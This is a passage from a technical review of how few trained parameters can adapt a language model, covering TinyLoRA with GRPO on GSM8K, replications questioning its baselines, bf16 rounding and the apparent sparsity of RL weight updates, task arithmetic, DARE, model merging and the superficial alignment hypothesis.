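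Several matrices can share the same coefficients. If each group of $n$ matrices shares one list, the model has about $196u/n$ trained parameters, and if all the matrices share a single coefficient, it has one. The figure of 13 probably comes from sharing one coefficient among every 16 matrices, since 196/16 rounds up to 13. The same rule gives 16 parameters for the 252 matrices of Qwen2.5-3B, which is the smallest count Morris and colleagues list for that model in their main results.

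| Method | Trained parameters | Smallest total for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training the matrices in full | $d_\text{in}d_\text{out}$ per matrix | 6,525,288,448 |
| LoRA | $r(d_\text{in}+d_\text{out})$ per matrix | 2,523,136 |
| One vector per layer | the model's width, per layer | 100,352 |
| LoRA-XS | $r^2$ per matrix | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | $u$ per group of matrices | 1 |

Through updates of rank two or less, 13 coefficients can still change all 6.5 billion entries in the 196 matrices.

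### The 13-parameter result

Morris and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method. The model writes several answers to each problem, in this case four, and each answer $j$ earns a reward $R_j$ of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group,

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_j$ more likely and the others less likely. A problem that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, teaches it nothing. The training data were GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, which the model went through three times. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven step sizes and kept the best, averaging over three runs.

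Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% before training. Training one parameter added about 4 points, training 13 raised the score to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters raised the score much less, to 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters.

In a second experiment, they trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six sets, ranging from GSM8K to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The table gives average scores.

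| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7B instruction model two-thirds of the improvement it got from training all its weights, and training 196 gave it 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pre-training on mathematical text, 196 parameters gave only 29% of the improvement and 392 gave 70%. The number of parameters needed also depended on the subject. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry and other sciences, training 13 parameters raised the 7B instruction model's score only from 25.7% to 27.1%, while training 196 raised it to 37.1%, close to the 38.6% from full training.

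Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their best score. Morris and colleagues expect that training a handful of parameters will be enough for models with trillions of parameters to learn many tasks. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest open Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion parameters. Larger models are also better at these tasks before any training, so the trend may reflect their starting ability more than their size.

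Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 parameters and barely improved with fewer than five. When Morris and colleagues trained 100 parameters in a 3B model from each family, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

### Why supervised fine-tuning needs more parameters

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between RL and SFT by what each method asks the model to absorb. For a problem $x$ with a given answer $y$, SFT minimises

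$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each fragment $y_t$ of the answer after the fragments before it. Every fragment counts equally, including choices of wording that have nothing to do with getting the sum right. The model can't tell which features of the answer matter, so it has to learn them all, and a small adapter runs out of room.

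In RL, the only new information is the reward, at most one bit per answer. Irrelevant features appear in right and wrong answers alike, so their effects tend to cancel over many samples, while the effects of useful features add up.

The argument explains the direction of the gap but not its size. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, far more than the 208 bits that 13 sixteen-bit numbers can hold. The experiment also changes both the training method and the source of the answers, because RL trains the model on its own answers, whereas the supervised runs used answers from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that imitating the model's own outputs might work differently. Supervised training on only the model's own correct answers would show how much of the gap comes from the source of the answers.

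*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to make the original model's output probabilities match those of a version already trained with RL. With the adapter, the original model matched the RL-trained model on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Imitation can therefore pass on what RL taught, at least with an adapter of 0.27–0.49% of the model's parameters. That would be about 20 million parameters or more in a seven-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell from this result whether imitation would work with a few hundred.

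### How much could the model already do?

In the results on harder maths, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% figure and the scores for full training from an earlier project, SimpleRL-Zoo, and they do not explain the difference. Their table also gives 76.0% for the untrained 3B model, which may be a coincidence. Measured from 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds 3.6 points, and training every weight adds 3.5.

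Prompts and answer checkers can easily cause gaps like this. For instance, a checker that requires an exact match may mark "72 dollars" wrong when the reference answer is "72", so a model can gain many points by learning the expected format.

The closest thing to a replication supports this reading. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor et al., 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, in 2,098 training runs. It measured accuracy both with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and with sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 90.9% with sampling. Training between 1 and 16 parameters with GRPO added at most 0.4 points.

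On the harder tests, the untrained model under one testing procedure also does about as well as the model with 13 trained parameters under another. The untrained model's scores in this study average 51.4% with greedy decoding and 48.4% with sampling on the six sets that Morris and colleagues used. They report 50.1% for the same model after training 13 parameters.

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes. They trained the 7B models on a different selection of problems, made all the matrices share one list of coefficients, and set the step size by a formula instead of tuning it. These changes could explain why their adapters gained less, but not why the models scored high before training. Most of the 15-point gain in the headline result probably came from meeting the demands of the test, and little from better arithmetic.

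The original Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training, has more room to improve. Training four parameters raised its sampled accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points and training 256 raised it by 16.9, compared with 28.5 for a LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters. But before this training, the model scored 43.5% with sampling and 64.0% with greedy decoding. Training 256 parameters raised its sampled accuracy to 60.4%, still below its original greedy score, and raised its greedy accuracy by only 3 points. This training mainly made the model more likely to give answers that were already likely.

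Changing a few parameters can also fix a simple fault. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often gets stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding. Kulkarni and colleagues found settings of two parameters that raised its greedy GSM8K score by 27 points from 41.5%, partly by suppressing the loops. They used Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings, fits a statistical model to the scores, and uses that model to choose what to try next. Training two parameters with GRPO raised the score by only 3 points, perhaps because GRPO trains on sampled answers and the loops arise in greedy decoding.

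The same caution applies to the bias-only results. Sinii and colleagues counted a correct answer only if it appeared inside a particular formatting command, and the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K under that rule. Kulkarni and colleagues, who also accepted answers without the command, measured 14.5% for the same model with sampling and 43.9% with greedy decoding. Much of the model's rise from 1.1% to 70.4% with trained vectors therefore probably comes from putting answers in the required format and choosing them more consistently.

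Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style has to change, for example towards longer answers. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesize that LoRA quickly teaches a model the format of reasoning that RL rewards and leaves its knowledge largely alone. They used LoRA and RL to train a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, up from 7, for about $9 of computing. A model trained from the same starting point with all its weights updated also solved 13. The result is impressive for the price, but picking the best of several saved versions on a 30-problem test inflates the score.

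Memorization may also help explain why training so few parameters works so well in Qwen. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. If so, the adapter could work by getting the model to recall solutions, which takes a smaller change than teaching it to find them.

### Is there a minimum size?

When Kulkarni and colleagues trained up to four parameters with GRPO in the original versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by at most 1.9 points. Bayesian optimisation did slightly better, but its largest gain was 2.7 points. Llama and Mistral could have improved much more, because rank-32 LoRA raised their greedy GSM8K scores by about 19 points. The few random directions available in TinyLoRA apparently didn't include one that helped much. DeepSeek-7B gained little even from LoRA, so its result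 is weaker evidence about adapter size.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that RL has an "expressivity floor", a minimum adapter size below which reasoning doesn't improve. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model with more than a dozen methods and averaged its scores over six sets of maths problems. The model scored 40.5% before this training, 44.9% after full training, 42.5% with LoRA and 40.7% with VeRA, which freezes random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them.

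Yet VeRA trains about 650,000 parameters in a model of this shape, 50,000 times as many as the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained. Another method in the same comparison trains only the model's normalisation layers, which hold fewer than 100,000 parameters, and reached 41.8%. A simple minimum count can't explain both results, but step size might. Yin and colleagues used one step size for all methods in this comparison, whereas small adapters often need much larger steps. Kulkarni and colleagues used steps 100 times larger for a single TinyLoRA parameter than for LoRA.

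Adding parameters can even make training fail. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems with several adapters. LoRA reached 20.3% accuracy on the training problems at rank 8, but only 3.5% at rank 256, which has 32 times as many parameters. QuanTA, an adapter that builds a high-rank update out of small blocks, reached 65.8%. These results come from single runs with large batches, and no method was clearly ahead in repeated runs with smaller batches. The results still show that an adapter's structure and training settings can matter more than its size.

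### Rank-one updates from full training

Researchers can also train all the weights and then check how much of the change was necessary. Cai, Cao and colleagues did this for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). They took the change that RL had made to each matrix, kept only its strongest column-times-row product, scaled that product up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original weights. The resulting models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Updates from SFT needed many more such products.

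The abstract describes this as recovering 99% of the performance gains, but the figure is a ratio of accuracies, which is a less demanding measure. If training takes a model from 60% to 80%, discarding the whole update still leaves 75% of the final accuracy. The finding still seems sound, since *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that rank-one versions of RL updates keep most of the performance on competition maths across several models. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rank-one part preserves mathematical reasoning but not the model's other knowledge.

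A rank-one change to every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B still has 2.5 million parameters, and Cai and colleagues could extract theirs only after training all the weights. Researchers disagree about whether training only rank-one adapters can find such a change. Yin and colleagues report that rank-one adapters limit reasoning, while Morris and colleagues cite work by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-one LoRA matched full training.

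### Tasks that need new knowledge

Almost all the RL results above for language models concern maths, where a pre-trained model already contains most of the information needed. Tiny adapters should do much worse when the task depends on information that the model lacks. For example, thirteen 16-bit numbers can store at most about six random ten-digit phone numbers.

Experiments with larger adapters gave similar results. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained language models on large amounts of code and maths text and found that LoRA at ordinary ranks learned substantially less than full fine-tuning, though it also forgot less of the earlier training. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a related difference in image generators. Using RL to train only steering vectors on a frozen model produced larger gains than the study's RL-tuned models had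 achieved. A LoRA adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors in reproducing the RL-tuned models' gains, but it reproduced more of the gain from DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator to draw a particular subject from a few photographs.

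## When a whole model is trained, how much of it changes?

Ordinary training can change every weight in a model. Researchers can compare the weights before and after training to see how many changed, and they can remove parts of the update to see how much of it was needed. After RL, more than two-thirds of the weights often have the same value as before. Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. In a more precise number format, nearly every weight changes, but by very little.

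### The weights that RL leaves unchanged

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared openly released models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). They counted a weight as unchanged if its value differed by at most 0.00001. By that measure, RL left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The pattern held across seven training algorithms and in long training runs. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of RL.

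Mukherjee and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as changing 5–30% of a model's parameters. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices in similar proportions, and only the normalisation layers stayed almost unchanged. In the four models whose ranks they report, the updates averaged 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank.

The researchers also tested whether the weights that hadn't changed mattered. After a normal training run, they noted which weights had changed, went back to the starting model, and trained again with all the others frozen. The second model did slightly better. With one algorithm, it scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the first model. At least 90% of its weights ended within 0.00001 of the first model's, but most weights move less than that in either run, so the match is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

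A stronger test would compare these weights with a random set. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, trained random 1% subsets of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Nearly all of the 20 subsets they tried per model performed as well as full training, although any two shared only about 1% of their weights. Performance held up with roughly 0.05% of the weights and dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 50,000 weights in the smaller model. (TinyLoRA can train far fewer parameters because each one changes many weights.) The random subsets needed step sizes at least 100 times larger than full training did, and the runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps. Even so, the result shows that the weights RL happens to change are one of many sets that work.

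### How rounding hides small changes

Because bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits, the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the gap is 1/8,192, or about 0.00012. A weight of 0.02 falls in this range and rounds to 0.020020, whose neighbours are 0.019897 and 0.020142.

Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the step size at each update, and a typical step size for RL is 0.000003. One update would therefore move a weight from 0.020020 to 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.020020 because the next value is 0.020142. To round up to the next value, the weight has to move by more than half the gap, or 0.000061, which takes about 21 steps in the same direction.

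If the computer keeps only the bf16 value, all of those steps are lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bf16 needs larger step sizes for this reason. Many RL systems instead keep a second copy of the weights in float32, which has 24 significant binary digits. Small steps add up in that copy, and the system rounds it to bf16 whenever the model runs.

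Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured how many weights change in a single training step of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They wanted the training computers to send less data to the computers generating answers.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 11 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 8 | 0.61% |
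| FP8 | 3 or 4 | 0.07% |

The training step is the same in every row, so the sparsity appears only when the computer rounds the result. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found the same in five models from three families. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept their bf16 value. Step size was the main influence on how many values changed. With larger steps, more changes survive rounding, but in their runs step sizes above about 0.000005 made RL unstable.

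These figures are for single steps. Over a whole run, the float32 copy accumulates enough movement to change many more bf16 values. The fixed tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used to count changes misses real ones in small weights. Near 0.001, for example, neighbouring bf16 values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96% to 72% in the most extreme model and ranged from 50% to 88% across the models they rechecked.

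*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a weight as changed if it moves by more than a tolerance proportional to its size, set small enough to catch any change in a bf16 value. By this measure, 36–92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. The choice of tolerance can affect the result as much as the choice of model. In DeepScaleR, a 1.5B maths model, 54% of weights count as unchanged under this tolerance and 77% under the fixed one.

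Zhu and colleagues then raised the step size, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which storing the weights in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a 14-billion-parameter model, RL moved no weight by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. RL can therefore be said to change nearly all of a model's weights, a fraction of them, or none, depending on the threshold used to count a change.

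### What remains of the sparsity claim

RL makes smaller changes than ordinary SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar performance on maths, one with SFT and one with RL. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged. Since both models use the same number format, rounding alone can't explain the gap.

The difference may have more to do with the training data than with RL itself. A model needs little adjustment to produce text that it already assigns a high probability. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they class as RL, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It left 81% of the weights unchanged in a model that had already learned from similar text, but only about 7%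 in models that had not. Limiting the size of each update may also reduce how many weights change. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) reports sparse updates from SFT with such limits in robot-control models.

The locations of the changes are also partly predictable. Zhu and colleagues compared which positions changed in one layer across five RL runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. Between pairs of runs, 55–60% of the positions that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They then rearranged the numbers in the matrices of two layers of a 4B model without altering the model's output. The overlap with a normal run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the structure of the pre-trained weights steers RL towards certain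 positions.

Rounding could also account for some of this. The gaps between bf16 values are smaller for small weights, so an update of a given size is more likely to change them, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Rewriting a layer changes which of its weights are small. Zhu and colleagues find that the changed weights are disproportionately small, but argue that rounding only amplifies a real preference. Comparing the float32 changes from several runs would help settle this.

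The near-full rank of the updates is only weak evidence that they are complicated. If training adds a single column-times-row product to a matrix and rounding then cancels the entries that are too small, the scattered entries that survive will usually form a matrix of much higher rank. This may explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly full-rank updates while Cai and colleagues kept almost all of a model's accuracy with only the strongest rank-one part.

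### Grafting a skill with a few thousand weights

Before researchers studied sparsity in RL, they had tried to find the essential part of an SFT update. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 13 classification tasks. For each task they looked for a small set of weights whose new values would carry the skill when copied into the original model. If $\gamma$ is a list with a 1 for each copied weight and a 0 for every other, the grafted model is

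$$\theta_\text{graft}=\gamma\odot\theta_\text{fine-tuned}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_\text{original},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. They began with the weights that had moved most and adjusted $\gamma$ by gradient descent to reduce the grafted model's error.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, were enough to keep about 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy. With the larger training sets, average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. When this few weights were copied, choosing the ones that had changed most worked much worse than searching for them.

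Panigrahi and colleagues got the 0.01% figure partly because they trained the model with plain gradient descent. When they switched to AdamW, a variant of Adam that is standard for language models, no comparably small graft worked well. Small grafts worked again once they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights, which pushes most changes towards zero during training. The figure also comes from a model with a tiny fraction of the parameters of current ones. The search needed task data and an adjustable number for every weight in the model, so finding the few thousand weights took far more information than storing them.

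### Adding and subtracting task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, kept the whole update and treated it as something to add or subtract. They define a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, and apply it to a model with the same architecture by adding a multiple of it:

$$\tau=\theta_\text{fine-tuned}-\theta_\text{original},\qquad \theta_\text{new}=\theta+\lambda\tau.$$

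With $\lambda=1$, adding $\tau$ to the original model gives the fine-tuned one. A smaller $\lambda$ applies part of the change, and a negative $\lambda$ moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a small step along $\tau$ makes a behaviour more likely, an equally small step the other way should make it less likely. This reasoning is reliable only for small steps, so Ilharco and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data.

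To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, researchers first fine-tuned it on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtract the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
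| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Train to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10,000,000,000 |

The random vector, a matched control, had no effect. The removal in the last row destroys the model. The percentages come from an automatic classifier's ratings of a thousand outputs, so subtraction reduced the number of toxic outputs from about 48 to about 8.

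Subtracting task vectors also reduced abilities. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs. In the largest version, subtraction lowered average accuracy on these tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector caused the same loss on ImageNet but lowered the average on the eight tasks only to 60.9%.

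Adding task vectors together combined skills in one model. Models made by adding two image task vectors reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best model made from all eight reached 91.2%.

A task vector has one entry for each of the model's parameters, and making one takes a full fine-tuning run. A researcher can then control the removal of a capability with one number, $\lambda$, much as a single multiplier controlled the removal of German in the experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues.

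Subtraction is less selective when the vector contains more than the target behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model about ordinary sentences. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven unrelated fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and removed the shared part from the toxic vector. Subtracting only what was left reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tasks.

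### Dropping or compressing most of the update

An update may contain much more than the model needs. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, tested this with a method called DARE, for "drop and rescale". It sets each entry $\delta_i$ of the update to zero with probability $p$, and divides the surviving entries by $1-p$. The average value of each entry then stays the same:

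$$p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta_i}{1-p}=\delta_i.$$

With $p=0.9$, about a tenth of the entries survive, each ten times as large. No further training is needed.

This works because each output of a layer is a sum over thousands of inputs. For an input $x$, the update contributes $\sum_i\delta_i x_i$ to one output. DARE preserves the average of that sum and adds random error with variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\delta_i^2x_i^2.$$

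If 4,096 terms are equal and have the same sign, the typical error is about 5% of the sum when DARE drops 90% of the entries and about 16% when it drops 99%. The relative error is larger if positive and negative terms mostly cancel, or if a few terms dominate.

Yu and colleagues found that they could usually drop 90% of an SFT update with little loss. They could drop more from larger models, and a 70-billion-parameter maths model kept most of its GSM8K performance without 99% of its update. They had to rescale the remaining changes, since dropping just 30–40% without rescaling made results noticeably worse. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) finds that performance holds when the dropping is random with respect to the product of each weight's change and its gradient. For small updates, the sum of these products is roughly the change in the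 model's error, and random dropping preserves performance because it preserves this sum on average.

DARE failed on models that had gone through continued pre-training, which is further training on a large amount of new text. SFT had typically changed weights by less than 0.002, whereas continued pre-training changed them by up to about 0.03, and these larger changes make the random error much larger. Yu and colleagues infer that SFT mainly unlocks abilities the model already has. The inference is plausible but indirect, because the experiment measures the size and redundancy of the update, and a small update could still contain some new knowledge.

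Another way to shrink an update is to keep all its entries but store each one crudely. In 2024, James Liu and colleagues introduced BitDelta, which keeps only the sign of each change and one scale $\alpha$ per matrix:

$$\widehat{\Delta W}=\alpha\,\text{sign}(\Delta W),\qquad \alpha=\text{the average of }|\Delta W_{ij}|.$$

This choice of $\alpha$ gives the smallest squared error for an update of this form. They then adjusted the scales so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned one, and reported little loss in models of up to 70 billion parameters. For the matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, storing one bit per entry takes about 0.8 gigabytes instead of 13, which is still a very large description. The method may suit RL less well, because a sign can't represent a weight that stayed the same.

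### Merging RL-trained models

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that sparse updates were harder to combine than denser ones in 7-billion-parameter maths models, although two models that change different weights might be expected to interfere less. They used several standard methods to merge pairs of models that different developers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives accuracy for one RL pair and the SFT pair. MATH is a large set of competition problems.

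| Model | RL pair, GSM8K | RL pair, MATH | SFT pair, GSM8K | SFT pair, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| First model | 87.3% | 72.5% | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| Second model | 90.8% | 80.1% | 86.2% | 45.5% |
| Average of their weights | 82.4% | 63.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Sum of their task vectors | 78.7% | 54.3% | 92.0% | 71.3% |
| DARE, then average | 83.2% | 63.4% | 95.5% | 72.3% |

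The merged RL models did worse than the model they started from, so merging more than erased the gains from RL. The same happened with every standard method in two other RL pairs. Merging the SFT models produced a large gain on GSM8K. Their apparent gain on MATH is less meaningful, because Wu and colleagues measure it against the average score of the two models before merging, one of which did very badly, and the merged models scored about the same as the starting model.

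For the 7B models, DARE dropped 90% of each update before merging, and the results were close to those from averaging the complete updates, so dropping entries doesn't seem to have caused the damage. But this isn't good evidence that RL updates survive DARE, because merging had already removed the improvement that DARE might have damaged. Wu and colleagues did not test DARE on single RL-trained models or test one-bit compression.

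They attribute the failure to RL updates that point in nearly unrelated directions, so that each model learns its own fragile shortcut. The direction of the updates can't be the whole explanation, because Ilharco and colleagues also found nearly perpendicular task vectors in CLIP, and those combined well. Wu and colleagues add that averaging moved the activations of RL-trained models into a region that neither original model normally used, whereas the averaged SFT model stayed in a shared region. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional projection of one layer's activations in 1.5B models, so it is weak support for an explanation of what happened at 7B.

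Their own merging method worked better. Where two models had changed a weight in opposite directions, it kept the change from the model whose output was more sensitive to that weight. For the RL pair in the table, this raised accuracy to 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, still below both original models.

The contrast between RL and SFT is weaker in the 1.5B models. Summing task vectors beat the average of the original models on GSM8K for two of the three RL pairs, while every merge of the SFT pair fell below that average on MATH. Some of these scores look unreliable. Weight averaging gives identical results, to two decimal places, for two RL pairs. DeepCoder, one of the RL-trained models, scores 57% on MATH but only 5% on the much easier GSM8K, which suggests the answer checker often failed to recognise its answers.

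## How much information does it take to adapt a model?

The size of a change to a model can be measured in bits, as the length of the shortest message that would let someone with a copy of the original model reproduce the change. Parameter counts don't allow a fair comparison between thirteen trained coefficients and 24 million zeroed weights, because the coefficients act through large untrained matrices and the zeroed weights all take the same value. Measured in bits, adapting a model to a task can take less than a kilobyte, and two changes whose parameter counts differ by a factor of a million may be about equally large.

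### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The interest in bits grew out of a dispute about what fine-tuning does. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that "alignment", the later training that makes it an assistant, mainly teaches it which format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Crowd workers rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and usually preferred them to answers from a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

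Raters may reward answers that merely read well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with right and wrong answers. Accuracy kept rising as they added training examples, roughly as a power law. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. They also trained two copies of Llama-3-8B, one on 1,000 maths examples and the other on the 1,000 LIMA examples. The maths copy scored 46.5% on GSM8K, and the LIMA copy scored 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it picked the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

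*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also rejects the hypothesis. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for Interconnects, Lambert points out that RL on maths problems can get a pre-trained model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many other tests, which is more than a change of style. He agrees that post-training (all the training after pre-training) mostly draws out behaviour latent in the model, but he objects to the word "superficial" and to the idea that a few examples are enough.

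Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define knowledge as superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only its output layer, the matrix that turns the final activations into probabilities for the next token. They froze the rest of Llama-2 and trained this layer to imitate Llama-2-Chat, the assistant version. The modified model matched the assistant on tests of toxic and unsafe answers, but achieved only 58% of the assistant's improvement over Llama-2 on grade-school maths and 78% on a test of truthfulness. In one maths problem, it copied the assistant's step-by-step layout and worked out three subtotals correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

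This definition is based on where a change is made, regardless of its size. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has 131 million weights, so an arbitrary change to it takes about 2 billion bits to write down at 16 bits per weight. A change to deeper layers could take far fewer bits.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs, such as maths problems, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

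$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}.$$

If the program can also read a model's weights $\theta$ at no cost, this becomes the conditional complexity:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

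A program that solves 90% of GSM8K without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. A program that can use a model might need only a few instructions. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that $C(T_\delta)$ is high and $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is low for many useful tasks. There is no principled cut-off for "low", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length.

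No general method can compute these quantities. Consider a task with no input and one correct output, a string $s$. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints $s$, called the Kolmogorov complexity of $s$. Suppose a program could compute this number for every string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This contradiction means the first program can't exist. As with footprints, though, the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound.

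### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any file it loads. The model and the standard software libraries don't count toward the program's size. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs in three ways.

One kind of program puts a prompt, such as a few worked examples, in front of each test question. To shorten the prompt, the program stores it in a compressed form that the model can decode. With this method, called arithmetic coding, a text of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ takes about

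$$-\sum_t\log_2 p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

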